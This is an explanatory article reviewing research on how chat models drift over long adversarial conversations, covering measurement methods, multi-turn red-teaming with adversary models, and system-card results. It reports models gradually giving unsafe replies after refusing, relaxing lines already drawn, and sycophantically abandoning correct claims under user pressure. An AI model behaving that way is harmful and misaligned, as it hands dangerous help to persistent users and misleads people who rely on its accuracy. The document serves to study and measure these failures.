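# Why language models drift, peak and revert over long adversarial conversations

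## What changes over a long conversation, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to be helpful and to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons. Most safety tests send a model one harmful message and check the reply, but users ask again, rephrase, argue and add context. When researchers imitate such users over many messages, the model often answers a request it refused at the start, or gives up a correct claim and agrees with the user's mistaken one. A systematic change of this kind over a conversation is called *drift*, as distinct from random variation between replies.

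OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against those safeguards. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements in long conversations of 50% on suicide and self-harm cases and 16% on harm to others, but still calls detecting slowly emerging risk a "difficult, long-term challenge".

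Recent models show the problem too. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models, four of them released in September 2026, for flattery, claims to have feelings and similar behaviour. Violation rates were higher in the later turns of 229 real conversations than in replies to opening messages. Some of that gap is due to selection, because the researchers chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations and a later one did.

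### How a chat model works from turn to turn

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. Between replies the model keeps no memory. Each time the user sends a message, the software puts the conversation so far into one long text, the *context*, and the model works from that text when it writes its next reply. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write this as a formula:

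*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the reply at turn *t*, *u*ₜ is the latest user message, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier user messages and replies. The *system prompt*, *p*, is the instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The function *f* is the model itself, which is the same at turn 50 as at turn 1. By turn 50 its input is longer, and much of that input is its own earlier replies.

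So a change within a conversation can come from only three places: the text, random sampling, or the software around the model.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so two runs of the same conversation can diverge. Over many runs, chance alone doesn't push conversations in a particular direction, but an unlucky early token stays in the history and can influence everything after it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, kept it and averaged over 2,500 long conversations for each model and harmful request.

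The software is harder to observe from outside. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the system may switch models in the middle of a sensitive chat, choosing for each message. Such a switch can change behaviour by itself. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested handoffs between models and found measurable effects, some of them improvements, even when a second model wrote only the final reply. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can draw on in a new one. Other software shortens the context. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave its smallest models only the ten most recent turns because the full conversation would not fit. Researchers can avoid most of these complications by running models on their own machines, as Salmani and Lewis did, but then their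 results describe the model and not necessarily the product people use.

### What researchers record

Studies of drift mostly track refusals, which are replies that decline a request, and *stance*, which is the position a model takes on a question, such as whether a factual claim is true. Depending on the research question, researchers measure changes in either one against the model's first reply or against its *default behaviour*, which is how the trained model answers the same message with no assigned role and no earlier pressure. *Reversion* is movement back towards the default.

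These studies also need someone to pressure the assistant, and few people will argue with a chatbot thousands of times. Many therefore use an *adversary model*, a second language model that plays the user. Salmani and Lewis ran two copies of the same model against each other, one as the assistant and one as a user with a fixed harmful goal, so that neither side was more capable. Tang and colleagues' simulated user is "persistent and confidently mistaken". It writes one colloquial sentence per turn, must bring a new argument each time and may never concede. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) instead used a script, writing all the user's messages in advance and sending the same ones to every model. An adversary model responds to what the assistant has just written, as a real user would, but by turn 20 it may be sending quite different messages to different assistants. A script avoids this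 problem but can't respond to the assistant's replies.

A *judge* then labels each reply. The judge can be a person, but is usually another model when there are thousands of replies. Salmani and Lewis used a classifier with two labels, safe and unsafe. Jamil and Schmitt added a middle label, "leaky", for replies that disclose relevant medical details without quite recommending a treatment. To measure stance, Tang and colleagues had a judge score each reply from 4 (the model firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse, where the model asserts the user's false claim as its own view). A human annotator labelled 100 of those replies without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 88.

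Changes in stance are harder to score than changes in refusal, because a model is sometimes right to change its mind. SYCON Bench, an earlier test, records the turn at which a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. *FIGS* (2026) argues that the simulated user in that test never gives a valid reason to change, so a model that never changes its position scores as well as one that resists only bad arguments. Tang and colleagues count only cases where the model gives in to a false claim or a stereotype, which makes giving in a fair sign of failure, but their test cannot show whether a model that holds firm would also accept a good correction.

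### The shapes that studies report

The pattern of change over a conversation differs between studies. Salmani and Lewis report a steady decline, with the share of safe replies falling from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by message 101 (turn 51). Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found a plateau, with the gap between a tested model and a stronger reference model fluctuating around a fixed level. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a sudden switch. As they added more example exchanges showing an undesirable personality to the context, the model's answers barely moved at first and then changed rapidly. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% and then fell to 53.1% over three turns. In the long role-playing dialogues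 of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models gradually reverted from the assigned character toward the way they answer without one.

These results do not yet contradict each other, because they concern different behaviours under different kinds of pressure. Even within one experiment, two measures can change differently over the conversation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), a simulated researcher repeatedly asked models for more novel and elaborate versions of a research proposal. The models' adherence to the original constraints levelled off after turn 2, while the complexity of the proposals kept rising. The claim that a model drifts is therefore incomplete unless the measured quantity is specified.

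### Three ways to count failures

Three common ways of counting unsafe replies can show opposite trends, even when the behaviour, the adversary and the judge are fixed. The *unsafe rate* at a turn is the share of replies at that turn that the judge labels unsafe, and the *safe-response rate* is the remaining share. The *share with any unsafe reply so far* counts a conversation as failed from its first unsafe reply onwards, even if later replies are safe. The *hazard* at a turn is the chance of an unsafe reply among conversations that have had none before.

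The table shows ten invented conversations over four turns.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| B | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| C | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| D | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| E | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| F | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| G, H, I and J (each) | safe | safe | safe | safe |
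| Unsafe rate at this turn | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Share with any unsafe reply so far | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Hazard | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

All three rows describe the same forty replies. The unsafe rate peaks at turn 2 and then falls, which looks like recovery. The share of conversations with any unsafe reply so far climbs to 60% and cannot fall, because a conversation that has failed once stays in the count. The hazard, which is the share of conversations with no earlier unsafe reply that fail at a given turn, falls from the start. At turn 3, for example, conversations A to E have already failed and are excluded, and only F fails among the remaining five, so the hazard is 20%.

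The hazard and the running share contain the same information. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the hazards, the share of conversations that have failed by turn *t* is 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₜ). For the table, this gives 1 − (7/10 × 5/7 × 4/5 × 4/4), or 60%. Unlike the other two measures, the unsafe rate reflects whether conversations recover after going wrong.

Researchers estimate the hazard with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after treatment. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the step at which an AI agent first takes a particular action, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to the first unsafe turn in conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation that ends without failing is "censored", because it lasted at least that long but nobody knows when it would have failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency*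 (2025) reports that the risk of failure changes during a conversation, so a single average failure rate leaves out when failures are most likely. The hazard can fall even if the model has not become more resistant, because the conversations most prone to failure fail early and leave the count.

The measure a study can report depends on when its conversations end. Tang and colleagues stop at the first collapse, so they report the running share, which they find increases with conversation length. A running share can only rise or stay level, so the useful finding is how far and how fast it rises. One of their models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, faced 100 questions that rest on a false premise. It had collapsed on 50 of them by turn 5, 76 by turn 10, 85 by turn 15, 90 by turn 20 and 92 by turn 25. On eight of the questions, it had failed to give the correct answer even in its first reply. Although the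 running share kept rising, the hazard, or the risk of a first collapse among the conversations that remained, held steady through turn 10 and then fell. Over successive blocks of five turns, it was 50 of 100, 26 of 50, 9 of 24, 5 of 15 and 2 of 10. The last figures are rough because so few conversations remained.

Salmani and Lewis, by contrast, continue the conversation after the first unsafe reply and report the safe-response rate at each depth. Because this rate can recover, its continued fall is more informative than a rise in a running share, which can never fall.

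### The rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these curves. The most direct is that repeated requests gradually weaken refusals by keeping the harmful goal prominent until the model's training to be helpful outweighs its training to refuse. Another is that the model infers from the transcript what kind of conversation it is in, so each concession makes the next one more likely. The original instructions may also lose influence as newer text accumulates, or the software may drop them from the context. Another explanation is that an assigned role or a user's pressure changes the model's behavior only temporarily, and its trained defaults then return. Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level, where the forces that push a model off course balance those that pull it back. The experiment itself may create the pattern, since an adversary model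 changes its messages as the conversation proceeds and a stopping rule determines which conversations remain to be counted. The judge may also create it by labelling the same kind of reply differently early and late in a conversation.

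## The case that persistent pressure wears refusals down

On the erosion view, a model's training to help competes with its training to refuse whenever it receives a harmful request. The model usually refuses at first, but Salmani and Lewis suggest that a user who keeps asking can change the result. The repeated requests stay in the context, along with the assistant's own warnings and half-refusals, and a model that has already partly complied may continue from that point instead of refusing again.

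People who hold this view trace the weakness to how developers train refusals. Most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful prompt and gives feedback on one reply at a time. A model trained this way gets little practice at refusing the same request for the twentieth time.

Salmani and Lewis studied how the safe-response rate changes when a user simply keeps trying. They kept the harmful aim and the procedure fixed, used no encoded prompts or other special techniques, and let conversations continue after the first unsafe reply. Other researchers who study multi-turn attacks usually search for the most effective way to break a model and stop once they succeed, often in fewer than five turns.

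### The experiment

Salmani and Lewis tested three models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. The number before the B is each model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. One of the two harmful requests was for specialised medical advice, such as dosing, that should normally come from a health professional, and the other was for dangerous information about building weapons. They withheld the exact wording and the transcripts to limit misuse.

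The adversary was a second copy of the model under test, with its own system prompt, and the only judge was the classifier Llama Guard 4.

Salmani and Lewis measure conversation length in *depth*, which counts single messages. The opening request is depth 0, the assistant's replies have odd depths, and the adversary's messages have even ones. Depth 11 is therefore the assistant's sixth reply, or turn 6, and depth 101 is its 51st.

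For the short conversations, they built complete trees. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening request, the adversary wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until depth 11. That gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, conversations per tree. They built ten trees for each combination of model and request, each from a different random seed (a number that initializes the random sampling), and scored every reply.

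Each extra message doubles the size of a tree, and a tree of depth 101 would have more than 10³⁰ branches, so this method cannot reach realistic conversation lengths. In the long conversations, the two copies instead alternated without branching, with 50 conversations run from each of 50 seeds.

The 2,048 conversations in a tree all grow from the same two opening replies, so they are not independent, and an odd opening could skew the whole tree. The long conversations don't branch this way, and Salmani and Lewis report that the two methods' results agree at the depths they share. The early fall is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which conversations they sampled.

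### How far the safe-response rate fell

On the weapons request, all three models started with a safe-response rate of 100%. The rate fell to 55% for GPT-OSS, 61% for Llama and 52% for Gemma by turn 6, and to 38%, 44% and 36% by turn 51. On the medical request, the models, in the same order, started at 90%, 100% and 85%, fell to 46%, 43% and 38% by turn 6, and ended at 28%, 22% and 15%.

The safe-response rate fell by more than half in every case, and extra attempts alone cannot account for that. A model with a constant 5% chance of an unsafe reply would still have a safe-response rate of 95% at turn 51, so something about the later turns made unsafe replies more likely.

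Most of the loss, between two-thirds and three-quarters, had happened by the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis put the start of the decline at about depth 3 or 4, around the assistant's second reply. Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, the rate dropped 47 percentage points between turns 1 and 6, or about nine points per turn. It dropped another 19 points over the next 45 turns, or about 0.4 per turn.

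That shape fits poorly with a simple version of the erosion view, in which every repetition does about the same damage. On the medical request, Llama's share of safe replies fell from 100% to 43% in five turns. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 16% of the remaining share each turn, which would leave almost no safe replies by turn 51, yet 22% were still safe. Either each new push does less than the one before, or conversations differ, with refusals ending quickly in some and lasting in others.

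An average safe-response rate of 50% could mean that, in every conversation, each reply is now equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It could also mean that half the conversations have switched permanently to unsafe replies while the other half refuse as firmly as at the start. Only the first is wearing down in the ordinary sense. In the second, refusals hold until some message gets through, and the average falls smoothly because this happens at different times in different conversations. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often a conversation returns to safe replies after an unsafe one. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations measure such recovery, but their two tables give only averages.

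The early drop could also come from rewording. The adversary's second message responds to what the assistant wrote, and a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another, so a few attempts may be enough to find a weak spot without any accumulated wear. In ADVERSA, another test with an automated attacker, successful attacks were concentrated in the first rounds instead of building up slowly. The best evidence for erosion in Salmani and Lewis's results is therefore the smaller, slower decline after turn 6, because the rate keeps falling even after the adversary has had several chances to find a better wording.

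### Milder messages, worse replies

Salmani and Lewis recognized that their result could have come from the assistant becoming less reliable or the adversary becoming more skilled. To separate these causes, they also ran the adversary's messages through Llama Guard.

Early in the conversations, the classifier labelled many of the adversary's messages unsafe and most of the assistant's replies safe. Over time, the adversary's share of safe messages rose and the assistant's fell. After depths 30 to 40 (roughly turns 16 to 20), the adversary's share stayed near or above 50% for much of the rest of the conversation. The assistant's share stayed lower and dropped further near the end.

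Salmani and Lewis infer that the safety of a reply depends on earlier parts of the conversation as well as the latest message. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have brought safer replies, but they did not. Old requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies all remain in the context, and once an assistant has begun to go along with a harmful aim, its own words may make further compliance more likely.

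Salmani and Lewis add a caveat that greatly weakens the argument. A message that Llama Guard labels safe may still pursue the harmful aim, through indirect wording or a follow-up question that looks harmless. "Can you go into more detail on the second step?" looks safe on its own, but whether the answer would be harmful depends on what the second step was. The label measures how harmful a message looks, not how well it works on the assistant. They therefore claim only that more explicitly harmful messages cannot explain the decline, not that the accumulated context is its sole cause.

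The unsafe replies may also be making the adversary's messages milder. While the assistant refuses, the adversary has to argue, and it keeps naming the forbidden goal as it does. Once the assistant complies, the adversary can ask short, polite follow-up questions. In that case, the two lines would move apart even if each reply depended only on the latest message and what it referred to.

Another possibility is that the adversary, itself a model with safety training, stops playing its hostile role as the conversation goes on. Its later messages would then apply less real pressure, so a continued decline in the assistant would point to a lasting effect of the earlier conversation. That would strengthen the case that persistent pressure wears refusals down. Deciding between these explanations requires reading the later messages, which outsiders can't do because the transcripts are withheld.

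If the argument does succeed, replies that keep getting worse after the pressure has eased must be getting worse because of the text of the earlier turns, not the pressure at that moment. Salmani and Lewis seem to accept this. They call the decline "consistent with a history-dependent process" and describe their finding as a loss of safety under sustained persistence, not as an effect of the number of turns. Conversation length, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's earlier replies all grew together in their experiment, and Salmani and Lewis did not try to vary them separately.

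### How much the design can support

Salmani and Lewis set out only to show that a decline can happen, and two requests are enough for that. They say their study does not estimate how common the decline is across harmful requests in general. The unsafe label is less clear-cut for the medical request, because general information shades into instructions that only a clinician should give, and another judge might well draw the line elsewhere. Two of the three models also gave some unsafe replies to that request from the start. The weapons request is clearer evidence of a decline, since every model began at 100% safe replies and the rate fell by 56 to 64 percentage points.

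Relying on one judge matters more in a study of long conversations than in one of single prompts. A constant error would leave the slope of the curve roughly intact, but errors that grow as the conversation gets longer could produce a measured decline even if the model's behavior didn't change. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a hostile conversation may influence the scoring when the judge reads all of it. They mention a comparison between scoring with the full conversation and scoring each turn alone, but give no figures. They leave other classifiers and human reviewers to future work.

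All three models are small enough to run locally. Gemma, the largest, ended with the lowest safe-response rate on both requests. But the models come from different companies with different training methods, so three are not enough to establish a trend with size, and Salmani and Lewis did not intend to rank them.

Using the same model on both sides rules out the objection that a stronger adversary outmatched the assistant, but it also means that each assistant faced a different opponent. Gemma's low scores may reflect a weaker assistant, a more effective adversary, or both. Two copies of one model also share habits of wording and reasoning, so the adversary may produce arguments that are unusually easy for the assistant to continue. A human user would have different habits and would probably get bored, change the subject or leave well before turn 51. Salmani and Lewis suggest repeating the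 experiment with human adversaries.

The study didn't include a long, harmless conversation for comparison. If the two copies had chatted about cookery for 50 turns before the harmful request, a low safe-response rate would have pointed to length as the cause, and a high rate would have pointed to the pressure or the assistant's earlier concessions. Without that comparison, the study can't separate the effect of persistent pressure from the effects of everything else that changes as a hostile conversation continues.

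### Multi-turn results for current frontier models

Developers of the most capable models publish some multi-turn results in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model before release. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes conversations in which another Claude model plays the user. Policy experts write the simulated user's persona, goals and tactics. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

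The model did much worse in some of these conversations than on single prompts. Without a system prompt, it gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single risky prompts about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% (±14 points) of conversations on the subject. For child safety, the figures were 99.9% and 84%. The tests did not include the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

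A gap like this is consistent with the erosion view but does not establish it. One poor reply fails a whole conversation, so the score would be lower than the single-prompt score even if the model never weakened. Chance lapses probably don't explain the whole gap, because at 99.3% per reply, a conversation would need about 73 replies before its chance of having no failures fell to 60%. But the conversations also contain harder situations than the single prompts, and Anthropic grades them against separate criteria. Each conversation gets only one score, so the results cannot show whether failures become more frequent as it goes on. Anthropic's description of the method also does not give the number of turns.

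Comments from Anthropic's reviewers provide more direct evidence. They found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", which is what erosion would look like in a transcript. They also found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, which is a different failure because the model had not yet refused anything. Several of Anthropic's tests make this second failure more likely because the simulated user reveals a deceptive purpose gradually, whereas Salmani and Lewis's adversary began with the harmful request. The reviewers said these patterns were not pervasive, and that the model continued to decline the most harmful steps even where it engaged too far with other parts of a discussion. In tests on covert political influence, for instance, it helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but would not produce the posting schedule and invented account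 histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent people. Anthropic still lists how well the model sustains its judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

Newer versions have not clearly solved the problem. On the suicide and self-harm conversations, the four earlier Claude models in the same comparison scored between 54% and 69%, and the margins of error overlap. In the card for one of them, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

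Adding a system prompt made a larger difference than changing the model. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, Fable 5.1's score rose from 60% to 94% on suicide and self-harm and from 84% to 100% on child safety. A system prompt can therefore prevent most of the failures in these conversations, at least for the length of the tests, so Salmani and Lewis's percentages should not be read as failure rates for a finished product.

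OpenAI also tests its models over several turns. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers multi-turn attempts to get around the model's safety training and mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, includes both kinds of test. According to 鲍's news report on the October results, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both models resisted multi-turn attacks better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. That comparison shows progress between generations, but a model that outperforms its predecessor can still weaken as a conversation goes on.

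According to 鲍, OpenAI says it trained the new models to use the conversation history to recognise risks that are hard to see in any single prompt. Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline they found to training on isolated prompts. If they are right, this kind of change should reduce it. Comparing turn-by-turn results for models trained with and without this training would be a good test of their explanation.

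Finished products also use separate classifiers, which can block an exchange even when the model would have answered. With its cybersecurity safeguards in place, Fable 5.1 resisted persistent attackers well. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan asked for information on 200 harmful or dual-use subjects and got useful answers on two. In Anthropic's own test, an attacking model could make up to 400 calls to the protected system, and Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. But that attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever an approach failed, so its calls did not amount to 400 turns of mounting pressure, and the protected model did not have to read every failed attempt before it replied.

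## The case that the transcript acts as evidence and pulls the model along

Before developers train a chat model to help or to refuse, they train it to predict the next token in ordinary text such as novels, interviews and forum threads. People in such text mostly behave consistently, so a speaker who has repeatedly given way or declined in an argument will probably do the same again. A model that predicts text well has to learn this pattern, and it then applies the pattern to its own conversations. On this view, an assistant that has made concessions keeps making them because more concessions are the most likely continuation of the transcript.

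On this view, the contents of the transcript can move the model toward complying or refusing. A transcript full of refusals should make the model harder to persuade, however often the user has asked. The erosion view instead attributes the drift to the user's repeated requests.

### Adding up the evidence

Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Suppose the transcript could show either an assistant that gives in or one that holds firm. The *odds* of giving in are the probability of that description divided by the probability of the other, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative values mean that giving in is the less likely of the two. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes an addition:

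log-odds after the transcript = prior log-odds + evidence from the transcript

The prior is the model's tendency after training. The evidence is how much better the transcript fits an assistant that gives in than one that holds firm.

If a model has a 1% prior chance of conceding, its prior log-odds are −4.6. If each concession in the transcript adds 0.8 to the log-odds, bringing the total to *L*, the chance of another concession is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴸ).

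| Concessions so far | Log-odds | Chance of conceding next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 12 | 5.0 | 99% |

Every concession carries the same weight, but the first three raise the chance by 9 percentage points and the next three by 45. Someone who saw only the replies would think the model had resisted for a while and then suddenly given in.

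Each refusal lowers the log-odds. If it lowers them by as much as a concession raises them, six concessions and three refusals leave the model at 10%, the same as three concessions alone. Three refusals at the start would take the log-odds down to −7.0, a chance of less than 0.1%, and the user would then need nine concessions instead of six to pass 50%.

In real models, each further example counts for less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore write the total as

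*L* = *b* + *γN*¹⁻ᵅ

where *b* is the prior log-odds, *N* is the number of examples, *γ* is their weight, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of further examples shrinks. With *α* at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the model reaches 10% after 9 examples, 55% after 36 and 93% after 81. Plotted against the plain number of examples, that is a long climb and much less like a switch. The S-shaped curves that Bigelow and colleagues report use the discounted count, *N*¹⁻ᵅ, on the horizontal axis.

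Tests of the formula used Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of similar size. The context held up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant said whether it would make a given statement, always answering as an undesirable character such as a psychopath or a narcissist. On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Its predictions of how many examples the model needed to pass the halfway point correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97.

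A formula with several adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped curves, so the better evidence comes from a second intervention. Bigelow and colleagues added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations (activation steering). Within a moderate range, this shifted the log-odds in proportion to the vector's strength, regardless of the number of examples, and moved the halfway point as the formula predicts.

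These tests differ from adversarial conversations because the researchers supplied every example, all the examples pushed the model in the same direction, and nobody argued. Real transcripts contain half-refusals, warnings and changes of subject, and nobody has measured how much each of these influences the model.

The theory alone also doesn't explain a falling average safe-response rate like the one Salmani and Lewis found. If a model updates strictly by Bayes' rule, the text it generates doesn't change its beliefs on average. For example, with a 1% chance of conceding, a rare concession raises that chance a lot, each common refusal lowers it slightly, and the two effects cancel. Some conversations would slide into compliance and most would settle into firmer refusal, but the average rate would stay level. For the average to fall, the user's messages must add evidence of their own, or the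 model must give its concessions more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

Statisticians call this cancellation the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for it, found violations, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The tests used data whose order carries no information. Order does carry information in a conversation, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a good reason to treat the formula as a summary of how examples add up rather than as proof that the model reasons by Bayes' rule.

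### Self-conditioning

*Self-conditioning* is the part of this pull that comes from the model's own earlier replies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* using a task with no adversary. They gave models a list that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

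To test whether longer contexts alone might explain that, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. They scored each new addition by itself, so a wrong earlier total did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors.

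Larger models were no less susceptible, but thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. That suggests the pull is strongest when a model answers without reasoning first, though checking a sum is easier than checking whether a concession was wise.

A model can recognize a mistake in its context and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined attempts at Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, in which the model had a faulty draft in its context and had correctly judged it to be wrong. New attempts generally still resembled the faulty draft, although Nvidia's Nemotron models did better. Being able to solve a puzzle without earlier mistakes in the context also offers limited protection. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without such mistakes.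 For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a puzzle without the mistakes barely predicted accuracy with two of them present (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

In ordinary use, the average effect of a model's earlier replies appears to be small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite the last one. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, they found that 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result, though most replies made no difference. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*,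 found that a model's errors and stylistic habits can spread from turn to turn, but that replacing its past replies with one-sentence summaries often leaves quality unchanged. If concessions behave like these errors, a few of them may cause most of the harm, and a formula that gives each one a similar weight would not capture that.

### When consistency makes a model resist

If the transcript pulls the model toward consistency, the pull should sometimes work against the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a case in which five models were asked to write either an email offering an employee named Alex their job back or an announcement permanently closing the role. Without any earlier conversation, they complied in all 130 runs. But when the request contradicted a position Claude had helped the user develop over earlier turns, Claude complied in only 2 of 15 runs. It was just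 as resistant when the position and the request were swapped, so it was not simply acting on a fixed view about Alex.

One result from Kimi, a Chinese model, doesn't fit a simple tally. The model complied in 8 of 15 runs after a history that pointed steadily against rehiring, but in only 4 of 15 after one that wavered before reaching the same position. Mixed evidence should have less influence than consistent evidence. With only 15 runs per history, the difference could be chance.

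The influence of earlier text also seems to depend on who it is attributed to. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models were more reluctant to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. The effect disappeared when the same answer was attributed to another model. A pure text predictor could still behave this way, because people in ordinary text defend their own claims more than other people's.

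Refusals in the transcript also affect later responses. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that inserting a refusal into a hostile conversation consistently lowered later compliance.

The results in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) only partly fit the transcript view. Jordan asked nine models for opinions about real institutions, either directly or after the model had refused a related request. The earlier refusal lowered compliance on three models, as the transcript view predicts, including a drop from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But compliance rose on four others, including from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5. The remaining two showed no clear change.

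Answering a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models, although a cooperative opening should, if anything, be evidence of a cooperative assistant. Jordan's explanation is that the effect depends on exactly what the model refused. If it objected only to the extreme parts of a request, agreeing to a milder one is consistent with that refusal. This explanation preserves the idea of consistency, but it means that nobody can predict the direction of the pull by counting refusals and concessions.

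### Changes of stance under pressure

Most of the evidence on stance comes from tests in which a user keeps disagreeing with the model, but an early experiment involved no user. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) asked a model to rate its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, had two other copies of it argue opposite sides over four turns, and then asked again. The average shift ranged from 0.3 to 8.8 points. The smallest shifts are no larger than the variation some models showed when they answered the same question repeatedly, but the largest cover almost half the scale. The copy giving the ratings took no part in the debate, so other speakers' text can move a model's stance even if the model itself has conceded nothing.

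*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tested 17 models on 500 conversations of five turns each. In the debate part, the model defended an assigned position while the user repeated one sentence of disagreement without giving an argument. On average, o3-mini held its position until turn 4.97, out of a maximum of 5, and hardly ever changed sides. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 0.83 on the same measure and changed sides 2.63 times per conversation, out of a possible four.

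A model that changes sides that often isn't bound by what it has already said. Hong and colleagues' comparison with base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants, suggests a reason. In conversations that began with the model on its assigned side, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was still on that side at the second turn 94% of the time, and the assistant version 45% of the time. For the small Qwen model, the figures were 71% and 15%. If the pull toward consistency comes from learning to predict text, assistant training seems to have added a competing pull toward the user's side. The largest models didn't become less consistent after assistant training, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model became steadier.

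Models also shift when nobody is trying to push them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics before and after they debated another model or read long texts. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% after ten rounds with a model that tried to persuade it with relevant facts. The corresponding figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 27.2%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading political books and documents.

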